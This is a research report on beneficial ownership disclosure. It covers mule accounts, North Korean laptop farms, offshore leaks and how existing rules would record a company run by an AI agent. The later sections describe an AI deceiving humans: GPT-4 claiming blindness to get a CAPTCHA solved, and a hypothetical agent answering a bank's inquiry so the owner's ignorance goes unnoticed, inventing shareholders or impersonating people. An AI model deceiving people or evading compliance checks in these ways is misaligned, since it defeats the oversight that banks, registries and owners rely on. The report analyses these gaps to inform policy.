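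The warning concerns stolen and invented identities, where someone has to fool the camera. Brandt doesn't need a generated face while she can send Lund. If banks get better at spotting generated images, some criminals may give up, and others may go back to paying people to show their own faces. The FBI has already seen criminals pay people to do this in a related kind of fraud.

### North Korean workers under American names

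North Korea earns money by placing its IT workers in remote jobs at American companies. The worker applies under an American's name, and the employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States. A helper there switches it on and installs remote-access software so the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a home full of these machines a laptop farm.

The best-established figures come from cases that ended in sentencing. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey ran a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies, earning North Korea over $5 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that both pleaded guilty and that a judge sentenced them in April 2026 to 108 and 92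 months in prison.

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to 60 months in prison for a scheme to steal Americans' identities and sell them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Two smaller operators, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, were each sentenced to 18 months. The workers they helped collected $1.2 million in wages, and their employers spent more than $1.5 million repairing the damage, according to Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*.

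A stolen name is enough to complete a form, but a video interview also requires a person on camera. In October 2026 the FBI warned that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, sit interviews or verify fake identities, and that they look for people under financial stress. Most of the names and addresses they give to employers belong to other people. An employer may therefore have a contract in one person's name, interview a second person and receive work from a third. A remote AI system could use the same helpers to conceal itself.

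The laptops have given investigators physical evidence. When agents raided the home of a helper named Chapman in 2023, they photographed machines labelled with the employer and the stolen identity used for each, according to Fortune (2025). She later had to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the workers. In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices, with help from CrowdStrike, a security firm that tracks the group. The firm, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), said the workers use the farms because without someone in the United States they couldn't receive an employer's equipment, get round location checks or pass identity verification.

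Prosecutors announced new charges soon after the searches, and no court has tested them yet. Prosecutors allege that two Americans and their associates earned about $3 million for North Korea from some 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025. They also say that a third American, whom they did not charge, ran a shell company that helped the scheme (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Six years would be a long time for such a scheme to last when each employer could see its worker's output every day, but the employers were getting work for their money and so had less reason to ask who was doing it.

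All the people sentenced in these cases were helpers. That is partly because police can reach people in New Jersey more easily than people in North Korea, but it also means that a controller abroad depends on somebody local, whom investigators can find and question. Brandt depends on Lund in the same way.

### Why two checks of one passport are not two checks

Suppose Quayside has to pass identity checks by both a company register and a bank, and each check misses 28% of false owners. Together they would miss 28% of 28%, or about 8%, only if false owners who pass the first check are just as likely as other false owners to be caught by the second.

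In an invented example, 100 companies have a false owner on file. Eighty use forged documents, and 20 use a front man who, like Lund, presents his own passport. Each identity check catches 90% of the forgeries and none of the front men, so one check misses 8 forgeries and 20 front men, or 28 of the 100 companies.

| Checks applied | Forgeries missed (of 80) | Front men missed (of 20) | Total missed |
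|---|---|---|---|
| One identity check | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Two identity checks | 0.8 | 20 | About 21 |
| Three identity checks | 0.08 | 20 | About 20 |
| One identity check and a weak payment check | 5.6 | 14 | About 20 |

Two identity checks together miss about 21 of every 100 companies with hidden controllers. The first check misses 28. Anyone it passes at those companies is probably a front man, so the second check is likely to pass him too, and it misses 74% of the 28. Multiplying 0.28 by itself gives only about 8 missed companies, because it wrongly assumes that the two checks fail independently.

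The payment check in the last row catches only 30% of false owners of either kind, while a second look at the passport catches 90% of forgeries. Yet adding the payment check leaves slightly fewer companies undetected than adding the second look. If criminals adapted and 40 of the 80 forgers recruited front men instead, two identity checks would miss about 60 companies, while one identity check plus the payment check would miss about 45.

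Even the total of 21 is based on the assumption that the register and the bank make their mistakes about forgeries independently. If both used the same contractor with the same software, the second check could miss the same 8 forgeries, and the total would stay at 28. This is plausible, as the FCA found firms that couldn't easily produce a customer's identity documents because a third party had done the verification.

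For the same reason, if a register, a bank file and an accountant's file all rely on Lund's word, together they provide only one piece of evidence about who owns Quayside.

### What does find mules

The signs of a money mule mostly appear after the account is open. According to the FCA, British firms that spotted mules promptly looked for unexplained deposits, money that left within minutes through a string of other accounts, transfers abroad, and quick cash withdrawals. The regulator also found cases that firms could have caught themselves but learned about from outsiders. In some, a new customer soon received deposits close to or above their stated yearly income. Other firms had never recorded a customer's expected income or turnover, so they had nothing to compare the deposits with.

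Firms mostly investigated alerts about the first account to receive a victim's money, and were slower to act on accounts further down the chain. Some ignored alerts below a set value. Only one firm checked existing customers against the fraud database in real time. In one case, a firm took more than two years to notice that another firm had reported its customer.

Shared devices are a second source of evidence, because a bank can see when a recruiter uses the same phone to log in to the accounts of several supposedly unconnected customers. India's central bank has built a tool called MuleHunter that scores how likely each account is to be a mule, using behaviour and payment patterns drawn from fraud across the banking system. Rajesh George (2026) reports in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi that it also tracks devices and internet addresses. As of March 2026 it was running in 26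 banks, each of which decides what to do about a flagged account, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Large-Ticket Frauds Drive Sharp Rise in Bank Fraud Value Despite Fewer Cases*.

In 2025 the central bank's governor said the tool was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month and had a good success rate, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month*. Without knowing how many honest customers it flagged or how many mules it missed, nobody outside the banks can judge that rate.

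Criminals can spread their logins over more devices. Spanish police seized over 170 smartphones when they broke up a €140 million fraud in 2026, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). The network had 67 mules and at least 800 bank accounts, though the article leaves unclear whether that total includes its 120 business accounts. The phones were probably used for transfers, and using many of them would also have made the accounts harder to link. Police instead found the network after noticing signs of laundering in 19 associated companies.

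Investigators also learn from people who come forward, and in fraud cases these are usually the victims. In July 2026 Delhi police uncovered a group that had allegedly supplied company bank accounts to fraudsters for three or four years. The inquiry began with a man who had lost ₹10,000 to a fake work-from-home offer. Police recovered 248 complete account kits and 28 fake company stamps, according to Prokerala's *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (2026). They arrested a bank branch manager, among others, and say that officials at a second bank helped to bypass the KYC rules.

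Complicit bank staff are a recurring problem. In July 2025 police in the Indian city of Surat arrested eight current and former employees of another bank for allegedly finding mule accounts in return for money, according to a government answer to parliament reproduced in TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud*. An identity check is of little use when the person running it is part of the scheme, though payment monitoring at head office may still work.

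Banks that wait for complaints can also miss mule accounts. Police in the Indian state of Bihar identified about 109,000 mule accounts in an operation covering September and October 2026, but only 7,728 of them had appeared in two or more complaints, according to Hindustan Times' *1.09 lakh mule accounts identified across Bihar; Patna tops list*. A bank that waited for a second complaint would not have acted on the other 93%.

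Much of this would not help with Quayside. The software looks for the pattern fraudsters produce when they move money quickly because the victim may call the bank. Brandt's money isn't stolen, so no victim will report her and she can leave it in the account for a month. Device evidence could still catch her if she logged in herself, since the bank would see payments approved from a laptop in Hamburg that Lund never uses. But if she phones Lund and he enters the payment, the bank sees only him.

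## What offshore leaks show that disclosure missed

If Anna Brandt had formed Quayside Imports through an offshore law firm, the firm's e-mails might mention her, and anyone who copied them could publish them. The Panama, Paradise and Pandora Papers came from such firms. Researchers have since compared names from the Panama Papers and from leaked bank and property records with official files to find what the official files lacked.

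### What the files contain

The Panama Papers are 11.5 million documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, dating from the late 1970s to 2015. They include e-mails, contracts and bank statements, and concern 214,000 shell companies, according to *The Value of Offshore Secrets* (Wagner, 2016). The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained them and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published its findings with more than 100 media partners in April 2016. The Paradise Papers (2017) came largely from another offshore law firm, Appleby, and the Pandora Papers (2021) from 14 firms that set up and run companies and trusts.

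Mossack Fonseca rarely dealt with a company's owner, because its orders came from bankers, lawyers and accountants acting for the owner. Journalists therefore often had to look for the owner in correspondence and copies of identity papers, and then ask that person about the company. ICIJ also published names and addresses from the files in a searchable database. Reporters linked Iceland's prime minister to an offshore company that he and his wife had used to hold nearly $4 million in bonds of Icelandic banks. His government was negotiating with those banks' creditors at the time, and he resigned after the reports.

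A name in a leaked file can also be wrong. Jean-Yves de Louvigny, a banker who found his name in the published data, told Mossack Fonseca that he had never been involved with an offshore company and demanded that it delete his name. If he was right, someone had entered his name without asking him, and a reader could not have learned this from the files alone.

### The owners Mossack Fonseca could not name

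The firm discovered on 9 March 2016 that someone had copied its data, and its staff began trying to find out who their clients were. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* described this effort in 2018, drawing on a second leak of 1.2 million documents, mostly from the months after the discovery. It reported that two months after the discovery, the firm still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands and 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, or about 28,000 of 39,000 companies in total.

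Mossack Fonseca's lawyer said that its clients were the bankers and lawyers who placed the orders, and that the firm always knew what it had to know about the owners. This defence has some basis, because British Virgin Islands law at the time let a firm rely on intermediaries abroad to check owners' identities, according to EuroLatam Lex's *Panama Papers*. A name missing from the firm's file might well have been in a Swiss bank's file. But the intermediaries did not always have it either. Nicole Didi, a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the companies, wrote in March 2017 that one client had disappeared.

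In April 2016 the Seychelles authority asked who owned some of the 5,379 active companies the firm had formed there, and a director admitted to colleagues that relying on third parties "could be considered a breach" of local law. Auditors from the country's financial crime agency later found violations of six laws and regulations.

Many owners of the 28,000 companies may have been entirely open with their own bank and tax office, so that figure does not measure how many controllers were hidden. Some of the other 11,000 companies may have had hidden controllers, since the firm could count a company as identified if its file held a name like Lund's.

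In the e-mail experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, providers in tax havens asked strangers for identification more often than providers in rich countries did. But most of Mossack Fonseca's business came through professionals whom the firm trusted to do the checking, and an e-mail from an unknown consultant would not have tested that route.

### HSBC's customers and the Scandinavian tax offices

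HSBC's Swiss private bank mostly knew who its customers were. It had recorded the beneficial owners' names even where a shell company held the money, as anti-money-laundering rules required. In 2007 one of its systems engineers, Hervé Falciani, copied the records of all 30,412 clients. He gave them to the French government the next year, and France passed them on to other countries.

Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, compared leaked account records with tax returns. The Norwegian, Swedish and Danish authorities had linked about 90% of the accounts with a Scandinavian connection to a taxpayer. After detailed investigations, the Danish and Norwegian tax offices found that 90% to 95% of the account holders had not reported the income from their accounts. The bank had the right names from its customer due diligence, but it sent almost none of this information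 to foreign tax offices, which relied on what customers reported.

The researchers ended up with 520 households from the HSBC files, 165 Norwegian and Swedish households from the Panama Papers, and 8,233 households that had admitted to hidden assets under tax amnesties in return for reduced penalties. The chance of appearing in each group rose steeply with wealth. Almost 1% of the richest 0.01% of households, those with more than $44.5 million, had an unreported account at HSBC alone. They were 13 times as likely to have one as households with $2 million to $3 million.

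HSBC's Swiss bank managed about 2% of the world's offshore wealth. If 1% of the richest households hid money there, and each evader used a single bank, then about half of these households were hiding money somewhere (0.01 ÷ 0.02). Those at HSBC kept about 40% of their wealth there, so the group as a whole would have concealed about 20% of its wealth. If evaders used several banks, fewer than half of the households were evading, but each evader was hiding more.

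The full calculation starts from central bank statistics on offshore wealth and assumes that 90% of it was undeclared. The researchers divided it among wealth groups in the proportions found in the HSBC and amnesty data, which gave the top 0.01% about half, although this group held only about 5% of recorded wealth. They then calculated the tax due on the income and estimated that the richest 0.01% had evaded about 25% of the tax they owed. Plausible changes to the assumptions moved this figure between 20% and 30%, and two deliberately extreme scenarios gave 12% and 40%.

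Random tax audits had not shown anything similar. Danish inspectors who examined 18,985 taxpayers line by line found that 2.2% of taxes went unpaid overall, and less than 5% in every wealth group. But inspectors who suspected an offshore account referred the case to a special unit, whose findings came too late to be included in the results. An evaluation can therefore report a low rate of concealment because it leaves out the method that the most determined people use.

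Self-reporting does not fail everywhere, however. Offshore evasion cost only about 0.6% of all taxes owed in Scandinavia, mostly because employers and domestic banks report most people's income directly to the tax office. Self-reporting failed where the taxpayer was the only source of information and had a reason to hide it. The company is often the only source for the owner's name on a register, too. But people with secret Swiss accounts had gone to some trouble to get them, and most founders of small companies have no such motive, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of the share of false names in a register.

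### Dubai property

The most recent large study of this kind, *Who Owns Offshore Real Estate?* (Alstadsæter, Collin and colleagues, 2025), uses leaked ownership records for 458,370 properties in Dubai as of about January 2020. C4ADS, a Washington research group, provided the records. Dubai has no public register of property owners, and no international scheme automatically gives foreign tax offices the names of people who own homes there. The study estimates that foreigners living outside the country owned about $68 billion of Dubai housing, or 30% of the total.

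Most of these owners had not hidden behind anyone. Dubai generally bars offshore companies from owning property, and the records usually give an individual's name, nationality and country of residence. The land department knew who they were, much as HSBC did. To see whether the tax office at home knew too, the researchers and their media partners compared the leak with what taxpayers had declared:

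| Country | Declared to the tax office | Estimate from the Dubai records | Share declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Property in the Emirates, 2019 | 172 owners resident in Norway | About 20% |
| Italy | €186 million of property in the Emirates, 2022 | About $800 million, end of 2021 | About 25% |
| UK | About 1,900 people with rent from the Emirates, 2021–22 | About 13,000 rented properties | About 15% |
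| Spain | €11 million of property, 2015 | About €106 million | About 10% |

The Norwegian figure is the most reliable because journalists had confirmed that each of the 172 owners was a tax resident of Norway. The declared total covers all the Emirates, not only Dubai, so the true declared share is probably a little lower. A looser comparison that also counts property declared by companies puts the declared share at 30% to 35% at most. Alstadsæter and her co-authors earlier estimated the undeclared share at about 70% and now estimate it at nearly 80%. The British comparison is weaker because it counts the properties of British nationals, some of whom may not live in Britain or owe tax there.

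A few of the Norwegians in the leaked data owned expensive property in Dubai, although their tax returns put them outside the richest 10%. The researchers suggest two possible explanations: these people had undeclared wealth elsewhere, or they were straw owners holding the property for someone else. If a tax official knew that a person with no savings owned a $600,000 flat, the official would have a reason to ask who had paid for it. Without the leak, the official would know about the lack of savings but not the flat.

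### What investors had not known

*The Value of Offshore Secrets* (O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume, 2018) identified 338 listed companies in the Panama Papers as users of secret offshore vehicles. Together these companies lost $174 billion in market value after the leak, an average of about half a billion dollars each, which suggests that investors learned something new. The vehicles had been used to finance corruption, avoid taxes and take money from shareholders. After the leak, the companies avoided less tax and sold less in countries with a reputation for corruption.

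The researchers estimate, conservatively in their view, that one in seven listed companies has offshore secrets. They extrapolate from one law firm's clients to firms in general, so the estimate is much less certain than the count of 338. It also concerns what companies own, whereas a beneficial ownership register records who owns them. A listed company can have well-known shareholders and still control a shell company in the British Virgin Islands that none of them has heard of.

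### People the leaks miss

Alstadsæter and colleagues checked whether HSBC's clients were typical by comparing how money was divided among customers' nationalities at HSBC and across all Swiss banks. The divisions were similar, with Scandinavians holding about 1% of the money in each. The researchers had no such check for Mossack Fonseca.

Matching a leaked record to a person also requires the person's real name. When a Mossack Fonseca company belonged to another shell formed by a different agent, the records did not identify the person behind it, which is one reason the Panama Papers yielded only 165 Scandinavian households. Someone who had used a front person would appear under that person's name. The leaks therefore most clearly identify people who gave their real names to a bank or land department but did not report their assets to the tax office. People who hid their identity from all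 of these institutions remain uncounted.

The largest holdings may be the hardest to trace. For the 2022 version of the Dubai study, researchers searched ICIJ's database for companies that owned property. They could not establish the nationality of about 7% of owners, who held 19% of the property by value, according to EU Tax Observatory's *Hidden in plain sight*. Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank show that companies and trusts held most of the deposits, according to EU Tax Observatory's *Who owns offshore real estate?*

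Nor did Alstadsæter and colleagues know which of the Panama Papers households had evaded tax and which had used their companies lawfully.

The HSBC files are also old. They date from 2007, before the Common Reporting Standard, under which many countries now automatically exchange data on residents' foreign accounts. Repeating the comparison today would probably turn up far fewer undeclared accounts. The Dubai records, from 2020, are a better guide to present conditions, but only for assets that the standard does not cover.

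### What exposure led to

By the end of 2016, ICIJ had counted 150 official or company inquiries in 79 countries into Mossack Fonseca, its clients and the professionals who placed the clients' orders. ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers* reports its data team's estimate that authorities had recovered at least $1.3 billion directly because of the leak. The true total is probably higher, since many countries publish no figures. The $1.86 billion in IFC Review's *Panama Papers leak has led to nearly $2B in recouped taxes* is probably about the same total in Canadian dollars.

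By March 2025, Canada's tax agency had completed more than 330 audits linked to the leak, which produced over $119 million in federal taxes and penalties, and about 110 more were still open (Rotfleisch, 2026, *10 Years Later*). ICIJ reported that Italy has recovered $66.4 million from all of ICIJ's projects combined.

Criminal cases have been less successful. Indian tax authorities filed 46 criminal complaints and carried out searches, seizures or surveys in 84 cases, but the courts are slow, according to GIJN. Al Jazeera's *Ten years since Panama Papers* (2026) reports that a Panamanian court acquitted Mossack Fonseca's two founders and 26 other people. Anticor.world's *The Panama Papers* (2026) reports that Christoph Zollinger, a former partner in the firm, has gone on trial in Cologne over about €13 million in lost tax.

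A stolen file proves little in court. Danish officials had to ask the taxpayer or the Swiss authorities to confirm an HSBC account, and in many instances neither cooperated, so the officials dropped the case. Leaked documents can be more useful in a civil dispute, where a claimant can use them to identify whom to sue. ICIJ (2026) reported that in 2026 the estate of a Jewish art dealer won a decade-long court battle over a $25 million painting whose ownership the leaked records had exposed.

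Mossack Fonseca itself did not survive. Clients left, some banks refused to process payments to it, and it closed in 2018.

### Where the owners went

To help some clients carry on, the firm offered to rename their shell companies, traded as Central Corporate Services in Samoa, and passed Panamanian clients to Orbis Legal Services, which hired some of the firm's staff. Other clients moved to providers in Guernsey, Cyprus or the British Virgin Islands. The manager in the Seychelles finally told Didi to take her business elsewhere and sent her a list of 67 local firms that offered the same services. When the closure was announced, Global Witness (2018) had predicted that clients would move, noting that half of the companies in the Panama Papers were registered in the British Virgin Islands, where secrecy still prevailed. The leaked correspondence does not show how many owners moved and how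 many gave up.

There is better evidence on how owners respond to new reporting rules. In 2005 an EU directive put a withholding tax on the interest that EU residents earned in Switzerland. Many then put their accounts into shell companies, according to Alstadsæter and colleagues. The Common Reporting Standard later covered financial accounts but left out buildings. In the Dubai study, Alstadsæter and colleagues cite work by Bomare and Le Guern Herry, among others, finding that some households responded by moving money from financial assets into property. They do not claim that this explains Dubai's growth. Foreigners' share of the market rose from under 10% in 2007 to about 35% by the end of 2009, years before the standard existed.

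Some people come forward instead of relocating. Amnesties in Norway and Sweden attracted few people until 2009, when the G20 countries forced tax havens to answer requests for bank information. Thousands of households then came forward, including 14% of the richest 0.01%. The very rich were slightly less likely to come forward than the well-off, perhaps because they could afford more elaborate structures.

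Western sanctions after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine led Russians to buy heavily in Dubai, as the United Arab Emirates had not joined the measures. EU Tax Observatory (2024) describes a dramatic increase in gross purchases but does not have enough information on how much Russians sold. Because the leaked ownership records stop in early 2022, the researchers tracked sales by estate agents with Russian names, who deal with Russian buyers far more often than other agents do. Nearly three-quarters of the extra sales in the first year were of unbuilt homes. The researchers take this as a sign that most buyers were investing rather than looking for somewhere to live, although a family planning to move later could also buy an unbuilt home.

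An owner can also change residence on paper without moving. Under the Common Reporting Standard, a bank's report on a customer goes to the country where the customer is a tax resident. A buyer of Dubai property worth 2 million dirhams ($540,000) qualifies for a ten-year residence permit, and purchases cluster around that amount. If Brandt bought such a flat and showed her permit to a bank in a third country, the bank might report her account to the Emirates, which has no personal income tax, even though she still lived in Hamburg.

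## What present rules would record for a company run by an AI system

Suppose Anna Brandt hands the running of Quayside Imports to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. The agent chooses the tiles, bargains with the Portuguese factory by e-mail, and tells Peter Lund which payments to approve. Quayside is now an AI-controlled company, meaning that an AI system makes its decisions, whoever is listed as owner or manager. Lawmakers did not have such companies in mind when they defined a beneficial owner, but under their definitions the recorded owner would still nearly always be a person.

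*Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Knobel, 2024) quotes FATF's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers only natural persons, so an AI system can never be one. It can't be a legal owner either, because an AI agent has no legal personhood and holds no title to assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). Every share in Quayside must therefore belong to a human or another company. Anyone who follows the shares upwards will usually reach a human, even if that human has not made a decision for months.

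### Knobel's four cases

In *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network described four ways AI could be involved in a company. The table applies the present definitions to each case.

| Case | Beneficial owner | Would the filing be false? |
|---|---|---|
| A human uses AI to invent an owner's identity | The human | Yes, because the named owner doesn't exist |
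| A human uses AI to register companies automatically | The human | No, if she files under her own name |
| A human founds a company and leaves control to AI | The founder, through her shares | Probably not |
| AI both registers and controls the company | Possibly nobody | It depends on whose name the AI enters |

Knobel sees little difference between a human inventing an owner and using a nominee, except that registries and banks would have to detect a person who doesn't exist. Brandt would benefit because an invented owner couldn't talk to the police. But an invented Lund would have to get past identity checks that the real one passes easily. Denmark's link to its population register would stop him if he claimed to live there. Delaware would have no record of him, because its formation papers don't list an LLC's owners.

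Automatic registration is the least troubling case for disclosure because Brandt stays in charge while the software picks names and countries and files the papers. Knobel compares the resulting companies to shelf companies, which agents form in advance to sell, and thinks governments should treat the two alike. If Brandt formed 40 companies this way and put her own name on each, every filing would be true.

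Countries could allow only people and companies to register companies, and make online users prove that they are human by solving a puzzle such as reCAPTCHA. Knobel thinks AI may one day solve these too. Evaluations of AI agents have produced some evidence of ways around such tests. In a 2023 case recalled in ACAMS Today, GPT-4 hired a human to solve one and claimed to be blind. This evidence does not show whether an AI could get past a bank's comparison of a face with a passport.

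A founder who leaves control to AI is a harder case because it depends on what control means. Knobel excludes simple automation. If Brandt writes a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, she still controls the company, much as a settlor's instructions govern a trust. Knobel means systems with "substantial autonomy" whose output even their developers can't always predict, explain or control. In his view, a founder with no technical background who merely paid for such a system could not reasonably count as the controller. The law might still treat her as the beneficial owner because she holds the shares, and she could then be liable for what the company does.

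Whether the founder can still stop the AI seems a better test of control than whether she can predict what it will do. A shareholder who hires a managing director can't predict everything he will do, but she controls the company as long as she can dismiss him. If Brandt can cancel the service, freeze the bank account and dissolve the company, it is fair to say that she controls Quayside even if she never looks at it. If only the AI has the passwords, she keeps the legal right to stop it but may have lost the practical means. The filing would read "Anna Brandt, 100%" in both cases, which would be true as a statement of ownership.

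### When no human is behind the nominee

In Knobel's remaining case, someone asks an open-source AI to make money. The AI decides by itself to set up companies, and the person who made the request may own nothing in them. In ACAMS Today, he gives a stranger example, in which an AI asked to design the most appealing shoe starts selling shoes to find out whether people like them.

This AI would need a company, and the paperwork is written for human applicants. Britain's incorporation form, IN01, requires the name and address of every initial shareholder, and an AI has no official name or address. It could enter the details of the person who made the request. If she didn't know, she would own a company without having agreed to it, much like a victim of identity theft. The AI could also invent a shareholder, which would make the filing false, or impersonate a human to buy a shelf company.

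The AI system could also hire Lund. When he fronts for Brandt, his declaration is false because it leaves out her name. If he did the same job for an AI with no human behind it, he would still hold all the shares, follow instructions by phone and collect his monthly fee, but no other human would own or control Quayside. He would have no name to leave out, so his claim to be the company's owner would arguably be true.

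A court might not accept that. Under the American bank rule, shares held on an understanding with someone else count as that person's, and a judge could decide that Lund holds his for whoever runs or pays for the AI. But there may be no such person, or that person may expect nothing from the company. Knobel proposes counting anyone who benefits financially as a beneficial owner, but if the AI reinvested the profits, that would also identify nobody except Lund, who receives a fee. Courts don't seem to have ruled on the question.

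### The fallback to a senior manager

Under the FATF fallback, a bank that finds no owner or controller records a senior manager, so a person's name can be on file even when no human decides anything. According to Knobel's *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (2026), banks also use the fallback when they have doubts about the people they have found.

Five investors could each put up 20% of Quayside's capital, agree to leave every decision to an AI, and pay Lund a salary to hold the title of managing director and sign where the law requires a signature. No investor would reach the 25% threshold. No human would have control by other means, because the investors have agreed not to interfere and Lund does as the AI instructs. The bank would therefore record Lund as senior manager, even though it had followed every step correctly and nobody had lied to it.

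An American bank would also record Lund's name, but in a different way. It would list none of the investors under ownership and only Lund under control, because as managing director he is responsible for running the company, even if he never does so.

Britain has no such fallback, so Quayside could state that it has no beneficial owner, if Lund's signing did not amount to control. This would be closer to the truth, but a company whose five human partners really share the decisions would file the same statement. More than 300,000 British companies had already filed it by 2018.

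### From formation to the bank account

In the United States, a founder who plans to leave an AI running her company has to deal with a state registry, the tax authority and a bank. Registry staff see the least. In Ohio, under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16* (2021), an LLC exists as soon as the secretary of state files its articles of organization, and the filing gives notice of only a few required items. The members can sign the operating agreement, the private contract that normally sets out who owns and manages the company, before or after that. When the company comes into being, there may be no document that mentions who will run it. A clerk could notice that the articles lack a required item, but could not tell from them that an AI will run the company.

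It is also unclear whether the clerk would have grounds to object. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) refers to a 2023 essay co-written by Nay, who runs an AI company. The essay argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez now propose a Delaware pilot for companies whose day-to-day manager is openly an AI. Each company would have a single member, either a person or another company, and would have to tell the businesses it deals with that it is an authorized test entity. Outside such a pilot, an American company's formation papers have no place to declare an AI manager, and the company no longer has to report its owners to the federal ownership register.

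The company next needs an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the federal tax number that banks ask for. The applicant must name a "responsible party" on the tax authority's Form SS-4. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by a firm that sells blockchain services, this must be a natural person with a taxpayer number who exercises ultimate effective control over the company. This is closer to what an investigator would want to know than anything in the formation papers. If Brandt can still stop the AI, she can reasonably name herself. If the AI has hired Lund, naming himself is hard to defend even if he owns the shares, but he would have no correct name to give instead.

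The tax authority is unlikely to check who controls a company before it issues an EIN. Arvanaghi (2026), in *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, says the online application takes about 15 minutes and the confirmation letter arrives immediately. An application that named no human would presumably fail, while one that gave a real person's name and valid taxpayer number would get the EIN whether or not that person controlled the company.

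Brandt then takes the papers to a bank, which checks her identity and records her as owner and controller. A bank employee may read the operating agreement. If it gives an AI authority to run the company, the bank could ask about that, although the ownership rule requires only that one human be named under control. If the agreement makes Brandt the manager and she leaves the work to software, nothing in the papers would prompt the bank to ask.

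### After the account is open

Banks also depend on customers to report changes. The account terms of Increase (2026), a company that provides banking services, require business customers to tell the bank when their beneficial ownership information changes. If Brandt runs Quayside herself for a year and then hands it to an AI, she could honestly conclude that she has nothing to report, because her ownership hasn't changed.

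Payment monitoring might catch a change in behaviour. If the AI buys and sells tiles at the rate Brandt predicted, the software will flag nothing. If it moves into cryptocurrency trading, the bank may get an alert, just as it would if Brandt had made that decision herself. An analyst would probably then e-mail the company for an explanation. But in the set-up Arvanaghi describes, the AI agent has access to the company's inbox, so it could write the reply and attach the invoices. Telephoning Brandt would be a better check, since the call might reveal that she did not know Quayside had stopped selling tiles.

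Suppose Brandt admits this on the phone. The bank may consider the account too risky and close it, or it may file a suspicious activity report. But under FinCEN's February 2026 order, the bank has to identify the owners again only if the new facts cast doubt on the information it has on file or if its own procedures require it. Brandt still owns all the shares and could dismiss the AI, so the bank could decide that its file was correct.

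### ClawBank's claim about Manfred

On 1 May 2026 a project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed a company without human help. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the claim, and other outlets repeated it. ClawBank said that Manfred had obtained an EIN from the tax authority and held a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet (Griffin 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

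Justice Conder, the developer, said that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had previously started and completed the legal formation of its own corporation, according to da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* (2026). Da Costa treats the whole story as reported, not confirmed, as does Unchained's follow-up, *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* (2026), which attributes the "first" to ClawBank.

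Public sources therefore show that ClawBank made the announcement and that an X account under the name Manfred Macx claimed to have an EIN and a bank account. Da Costa, BlockEden.xyz and Unchained don't name the bank or the state where Manfred filed. Sources also differ on what Manfred formed, since Conder spoke of a corporation and BlockEden.xyz describes a single-member LLC. The formation certificate would settle this, and the EIN application would show which human, if any, ClawBank had named.

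Software could plausibly have filled in the forms, since other companies now sell this as a service, but it is less plausible that no human took part. According to BlockEden.xyz, ClawBank must have either named Conder or another human as the responsible party on the tax form, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or made a statement that the tax authority would consider inaccurate. Manfred also has no passport, so the bank that opened its account either accepted a human's documents or made an exception that nobody has publicly explained.

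More likely, a human was named on both the tax and bank forms. BlockEden.xyz reports that ClawBank said the company operates within existing American rules on ownership and tax. Those rules call for a human name on each form.

If Conder was the named human, Manfred's company falls somewhere between two of Knobel's cases, automatic registration and a founder who leaves control to AI. Unchained's follow-up gives a little evidence on which is closer. Two of ClawBank's incorporated agents negotiated the price and deadline of a sale and signed the contract electronically. Conder said he had given them one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and that they chose to trade a logo. The agents had a good deal of autonomy, but Conder was paying attention and presumably could have stopped them.

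### What Meow still asks of a human

Meow, an American financial technology company, has published much more about how its service works, though in marketing posts. According to *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), since 28 May 2026 a customer's AI agent has been able to form an LLC or corporation in any American state and then apply for a bank account in the same conversation. Meow is not a bank, and partner banks hold the accounts.

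Crawford (2026), in *Form Your LLC in Claude*, describes a trial with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude prompted him for the company's type, state, name and beneficial owner, then filed the papers in Delaware and applied for the EIN. After the EIN was issued, the application went to the partner bank for a compliance review, which Crawford describes as straightforward for ordinary companies and deeper for those with unusual ownership.

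Besides answering these questions, Crawford only had to complete an identity check run by Plaid, a contractor. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Arvanaghi says this step requires a human "by design, not by limitation" and takes about five minutes. Plaid keeps the documents, so Claude never sees them.

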